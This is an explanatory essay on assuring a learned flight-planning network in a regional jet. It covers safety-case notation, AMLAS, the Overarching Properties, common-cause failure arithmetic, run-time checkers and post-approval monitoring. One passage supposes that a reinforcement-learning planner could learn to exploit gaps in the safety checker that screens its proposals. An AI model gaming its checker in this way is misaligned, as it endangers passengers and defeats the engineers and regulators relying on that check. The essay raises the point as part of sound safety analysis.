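Arrows connect each claim to its support and must never form a loop. An applicant could easily create one by arguing that the planner is safe enough because the checker blocks its errors, and that the checker is good enough because the planner seldom errs. To break the loop, the applicant has to measure how often the planner errs with the checker switched off.

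Under the standard, an assumption is a statement the author has deliberately left unsupported. Reviewers should therefore closely examine the ovals, which contain the assumptions. If "the planner and the checker fail independently" appears in one, the applicant has assumed the most doubtful part of the case. SCSC warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true, and recommends that reviewers argue against the argument presented.

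*Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, classes the process that developers followed and the competence of their staff as indirect evidence. Much of learning assurance is indirect evidence too. It makes a good network more likely, but an applicant also needs direct evidence of what the finished network does.

### Where aviation asks for a safety case

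European rules require air traffic service providers to document an argument that changes to their systems meet safety criteria and will continue to meet them. British military aircraft also need safety cases. For a civil airliner, the applicant instead shows compliance with set rules and objectives, such as 25.1309 and the 71 objectives of DO-178C at Level A.

A list of objectives also rests on an argument, but the committee that wrote the list has already made that argument, so the applicant doesn't have to explain why tracing code to requirements makes an aircraft safer. This saves a lot of work when the product resembles those the committee had in mind. For a learned planner, several objectives lose their meaning, and the applicant has to supply the missing reasoning, probably in the project's special condition or issue paper. A safety case for the regional jet would add to the usual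 compliance evidence rather than replace it.

An aircraft can have a safety case and still be unsafe. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the people who compiled the safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is, so a useful safety case also states the strongest reason to doubt each claim.

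### AMLAS, an argument built during development

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. Developers set the scope, turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model, and then justify the data, training, verification and deployment in turn. Much of this work resembles learning assurance, but AMLAS adds a template argument for developers to fill in at each stage.

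In the verification stage, for example, developers need more than a good test score. They must also support the claims that the testers worked independently of the people who trained the model, that the test data suit the purpose of the requirement, and that the test computer is representative of the one used in service. If the nine-action planner passed every test but only 2% of the test flights were near mountains, the result would provide little evidence that it meets a requirement on descents near terrain. Paterson and colleagues want the verification data to contain a disproportionate number of difficult but realistic cases.

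AMLAS covers only the learned component, so developers have to combine it with guidance for the whole system. It was also designed mainly for supervised learning in perception and prediction. Paterson and colleagues list open questions that matter for a planner, including how to define precise measures for safety requirements and how to justify the choice of data.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning, using a delivery vehicle that drives to a goal as its example. The order of the stages becomes a problem because developers write the reward during the training stage, but the reward influences which situations the vehicle explores, and therefore the data they justified one stage earlier. For a planner, the arguments for these two stages would have to refer to each other, and developers would have to revisit both if they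 changed the reward. The paper leaves a full demonstration on a physical robot to future work.

### The Overarching Properties, an argument about the finished product

In 2015 the FAA brought together specialists to look for a few properties that would justify approving any product, however its makers developed it. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019), a NASA report, explains the three they settled on. Intent means that the written description of the product's behaviour correctly and completely captures what its users, the regulations and the safety assessment require. Correctness means that the product follows this description in all foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the product that the description doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

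The planner fails on Intent if its written description overlooks that many flights may divert to the same airport, even if the planner follows that description faithfully. It fails on Correctness if the description is right but the network steers the aircraft towards a storm. Innocuity is difficult to show for a neural network because nobody can sort its weights into those the description requires and those it doesn't. The applicant could argue instead that the mask and the checker stop any surplus behaviour from doing harm.

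Using the three properties still requires a safety assessment, which must include a search for errors that several parts have in common. Holloway also says that his report is not official guidance and that nobody has conclusively shown that the properties are sufficient.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) criticises the properties as too abstract to be a complete means of compliance. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, reply that the abstraction is deliberate, because it lets applicants use methods that existing standards don't recognise. Both points seem right. The properties give a reviewer good questions to ask about the whole jet, but they don't specify how much data is enough. AMLAS is more helpful for the planner's part of the argument.

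### What published cases left unproven

Daw and Holloway list five studies that apply the properties to learned aviation functions. The most instructive concerns a neural network that monitors battery health in a backup power supply for flight recorders. Its developers showed that the monitor would do no harm (Innocuity) but could not fully demonstrate that it would do its job (Intent and Correctness), because they couldn't show that their data were representative. A planner behind a checker could easily have the same problem.

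In a study of a neural network for peripheral detection, it was difficult to specify the operational design domain and to decide how much verification was enough. A third study, on a vision-based landing aid, based its argument on training data, performance measures and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. A fourth combined mathematical proofs with in-flight safety nets for a collision-avoidance network that, like the ACAS Xu networks, imitates a validated table. The fifth concerned engine monitoring. Daw and Holloway conclude that projects are using the properties successfully, but Holloway helped create them, and the battery study shows only that they can expose a gap, not how to close it.

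Other published cases are also partial. Paterson and colleagues cite a full AMLAS argument for a wildfire alert system, but that argument centres on two hazards, missing a real emergency and reporting a false one. A planner can go wrong in many more ways. Werner tried his framework on the collision-avoidance system PYCASX, and he says the framework meets only some of EASA's objectives and is not enough for a complete assurance case. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) applies the three properties to a system closer to a planner, a reinforcement-learning controller with a run-time assurance switch. However, it only outlines the argument, and no regulator appears to have accepted it.

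Some researchers want to update the safety case while the aircraft operates. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a "dynamic" assurance case for an aviation platform with a deep neural network. During operation, software calculates how confident observers can be that the system still has a stated property. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) gives the example of an aircraft following the runway centreline, which is easier to measure than any property of a diversion.

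### A safety case for the nine-action planner

The top claim might be that the regional jet, with this version of the planner, is acceptably safe for passenger flights with two pilots, at the listed airports and in the declared weather. No one could judge whether the planner is safe by itself, because the harm from a bad proposal depends on the rest of the jet. Six claims support the top one.

| Claim | Main evidence | Strongest doubt |
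|---|---|---|
| The action set excludes the actions that written rules identify as unsafe | Level A evidence for the mask, and a check of the safe set K | K may leave out a quantity that matters, such as fuel |
| The checker refuses unsafe proposals that the mask allows | Seeded unsafe proposals, and rules traced to code | The checker may share a false reading or a wrong assumption with the planner |
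| The fallback works from every state in which the checker may need it | Flight tests and simulation at many weights, speeds and altitudes | An escape from terrain may lead into traffic |
| The planner seldom makes unsafe proposals | Unseen test flights, simulated encounters and learning-assurance records | Service may bring conditions that the tests left out |
| Pilots can understand a proposal and reject it in time | Simulator trials that count each pilot's first seeded error | Pilots may check less after years of good proposals |
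| The jet stays as safe in service as it was at approval | Recorded proposals and verdicts, with limits that trigger an investigation | A slow decline may go unnoticed for months |

Each row describes one part of the system, but an accident usually involves several, so the applicant should also follow each hazard through all six rows. The mask, the checker and the fallback all offer protection against a descent towards a ridge, but not against a diversion to an airport with a blocked runway, because none of them receives radio messages. Protection against that hazard depends on the pilot and on an air traffic controller refusing the landing. If the safety case relies on the controller, the applicant has to state this, since the manufacturer can't test or train controllers.

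The case also has to cover harm from misuse of equipment that works properly, such as leaving the planner on outside its operational design domain. It also has to cover harm that occurs when the planner stops making proposals, because a crew that has come to rely on it may be slow to notice.

### How one shared fault outweighs everything else

All the figures in this calculation are invented. As before, the planner makes a fatal proposal once in 10,000 flight hours and the checker independently misses 1 in 100,000 of them, which gives 10⁻⁹ per hour and just meets the target for a catastrophic failure condition. If a shared altitude fault also defeats both once in 10 million hours, the total becomes

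10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁷ = 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The shared fault accounts for 99% of this total, so making the checker ten times better would reduce it by less than 1%. Over 60 million flight hours, a fleet would have an average of about six such accidents instead of 0.06.

Even if a false altitude is dangerous only near high ground, where the jet spends perhaps 5% of its time, the shared fault would contribute 5 × 10⁻⁹, five times the target. The risk is higher if the fault lasts until landing, because every flight ends close to the ground. The rule against single failures would also prohibit the design, whatever the calculated rate.

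Suppose the engineers add an independent altitude source that exposes 999 of every 1,000 such faults in time. They also have to count cases where the checker correctly refuses a proposal but the fallback fails. If the fallback fails once in 100,000 uses, and each failure is fatal, this adds another 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour. The table gives the expected accidents in a billion flight hours.

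| Cause | Original design | With a second altitude source | With a better checker and fallback as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner errs and the checker misses it | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A shared altitude fault defeats both | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The checker refuses but the fallback fails | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 102 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

In the last column, the checker misses 1 in 200,000 unsafe proposals and the fallback fails once in 500,000 uses. To support these figures by the usual statistical rule, the applicant would need to test the checker on about 600,000 seeded unsafe proposals without a miss and run the fallback about 1.5 million times without a failure. Simulation makes this many tests possible, but the results are only as reliable as the simulator. The table omits the pilot's review because nobody has a sound way to quantify it.

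### Looking for common causes

The sum is only as accurate as the list of shared faults. To find these faults, engineers carry out a common-cause analysis, which ARP4761 divides into three parts. In a zonal safety analysis, they look at equipment installed close together, such as a planner and a checker in the same bay under the same water pipe. In a particular risks analysis, they consider outside events such as lightning, fire or a bursting engine. In a common mode analysis, they look for shared designs, parts, data and mistakes.

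For the planner, the common mode analysis would probably matter most. Engineers would have to look for shared sensors, maps and performance assumptions, and for processors with the same design flaw. If the manufacturer trained the planner and tested the checker in the same simulator, any type of windshear missing from that simulator would be absent from both the training and the tests. A maintenance worker could also load an outdated database into both computers.

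Counting failures can't show that the list of shared elements is complete, because confirming that shared faults are rare enough would again take about 3 billion flight hours. The applicant can only find shared elements, remove them where possible, and explain why the rest are harmless. Outside reviewers are useful because a team is unlikely to notice an assumption that all its members share.

### Does a planner behind a strong checker need its own assurance?

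Engineers disagree about how much evidence the planner itself needs. Nagarajan and colleagues present run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function during design. The best argument for this approach is that if a proof about the checker and fallback covers even the planner's worst possible proposal, the planner's quality doesn't affect whether the jet hits the ground.

Regulators are stricter and, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report, do not relax their requirements for a learned component just because it is part of a larger system. There are four good reasons for this caution.

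A checker that blocks the planner's bad proposals can't replace them with good ones. If the planner errs so often that the system keeps disconnecting it, two pilots can plan the flight themselves. But in a jet that relied on the planner to make up for a smaller crew, losing it could itself be a serious failure.

A poor planner also triggers the fallback more often. If the planner in the improved design made a fatal proposal every 10 hours instead of every 10,000, the expected number of accidents in a billion hours would rise from 0.8 to about 700. To compensate, the checker and the fallback would have to be about a thousand times more reliable, and the applicant would need hundreds of millions of trials to show it. A proof could replace these trials only to the extent that its model of the jet and its surroundings is right.

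Common causes can defeat even a strong checker, so evidence about how the planner responds to false readings belongs in the case.

The checker doesn't model every hazard, so it may accept a diversion to an airport that is filling up, or a series of small turns that use up fuel and distract the crew. A planner trained by reinforcement learning behind a checker could learn to exploit these gaps, because nothing in its training penalises doing so.

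The applicant needs evidence of how often the planner makes unsafe proposals, what harm it can do while the checker works perfectly, and what the planner and checker have in common. This doesn't mean that the planner needs the same assurance as the checker. Gathering this evidence is a realistic aim for a Level C component. Nagarajan and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Hook and colleagues on autopilots for small aeroplanes, which included a high-level assurance case. It similarly found that engineers need not treat the complex function as a black box, so they can take partial credit for assurance work already done on it.

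### What to record and watch after approval

Approval rests on predictions about how the planner will perform in service, and the manufacturer should check them. Bezzecchi and colleagues give three purposes for recording data from an AI system: monitoring its safe use, keeping the applicant's safety assessment up to date, and investigating accidents and incidents. For the planner, each record should contain the twenty inputs, the nine scores, the masked actions, the proposal, the verdict and the reason for it, the pilot's response and the software version. A record would take perhaps 150 bytes, so at 720 proposals an hour, a jet would store about 0.1 megabytes per flight hour. This is little enough data that the manufacturer should record every proposal, not only the refusals.

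Suppose 50 jets each fly 250 hours a month, and the checker refuses 73 proposals in 10,000 hours, of which 72 are false alarms. That is about 91 refusals a month. Chance alone would rarely push the number above 120, so a rise of about a third would stand out within a month. Unsafe proposals are much harder to track. At one in 10,000 hours, the fleet would produce about one a month, and the manufacturer would need about seven months to have a good chance of noticing that the rate had doubled. Somebody would also have to review every refusal to find out which were correct.

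The rate at which pilots reject the planner's proposals can't show whether they are still checking them, so airlines should keep testing crews in the simulator with deliberately planted errors.

Paterson and colleagues distinguish monitoring during operation, which can trigger a fallback, from a slower review of whether the safety requirements still make sense. They cite an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could detect a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. Nobody had identified this hazard during design, and the developers had to reconsider their hazard analysis when use of the system revealed it. A planner could create a similarly unforeseen hazard when many jets carry it. Diverting one jet to Hanover may be sensible, but if the planner proposes this to 20 jets during the same storm, it helps to fill the airport.

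Aviation law already requires reports of dangerous events. European rules generally give people and organisations 72 hours to report occurrences that may pose a significant risk, and American rules generally give manufacturers 24 hours to report certain failures, malfunctions and defects. These rules may not cover a proposal that would have been fatal if the checker had not refused it, since nothing broke and the flight continued normally. The manufacturer and the regulator should settle whether such proposals must be reported before the planner enters service, because they are the best early warning available.

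### Which changes need a new approval?

In Europe, a change to an approved design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness, and major otherwise. An approved design organisation can usually handle minor changes itself, but major ones generally go to EASA. The FAA makes a similar distinction. No adopted rule appears to specify how to classify a retrained network, so the last column of this table is a judgement.

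| Change | Evidence it could invalidate | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording on the display | Pilot trials, if the meaning changes | Minor |
| Retraining on more flights, with the same inputs and actions | Tests and proofs of the planner, and its rate of unsafe proposals | Major, at least at first |
| A tenth action | Nearly everything, including the mask, the checker and pilot training | Major |
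| A new processor | Timing, rounding and the match with the trained network | Major, unless tests show that nothing relevant changed |
| New checker limits | The checker's tests, and the planner's if it trained with those limits | Major |

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), which draws on standards and interviews with experts, finds that practical guidance for systems in service remains vague or depends on processes led by developers and operators. It proposes a framework that includes detecting drift and overseeing retraining. Drift can change the right answer even while the inputs stay the same, as when an airport stops accepting diversions at night, and a monitor that checks only the inputs would miss this.

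Run-time assurance can simplify updates only to a limited extent, because the accident rate still depends on the planner. If retraining raised the planner's rate of fatal proposals from one in 10,000 hours to one in 1,000, the expected accidents in the improved design would rise from 0.8 to about 7 per billion hours, even if the checker stayed the same.

Before installing a new network, the manufacturer could run it on recorded situations and compare its proposals with the old network's. Records covering 10,000 hours contain 7.2 million proposals. If the networks disagree on 1% of them, the checker could sort those 72,000 cases by seriousness, and pilots could review the most serious and a random sample of the rest. The new network would still need closed-loop simulation and some flights in shadow operation. A manufacturer that expects to retrain every year could ask the regulator to approve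 this procedure in advance, with fixed limits on what may change and a new approval required if any limit is exceeded.
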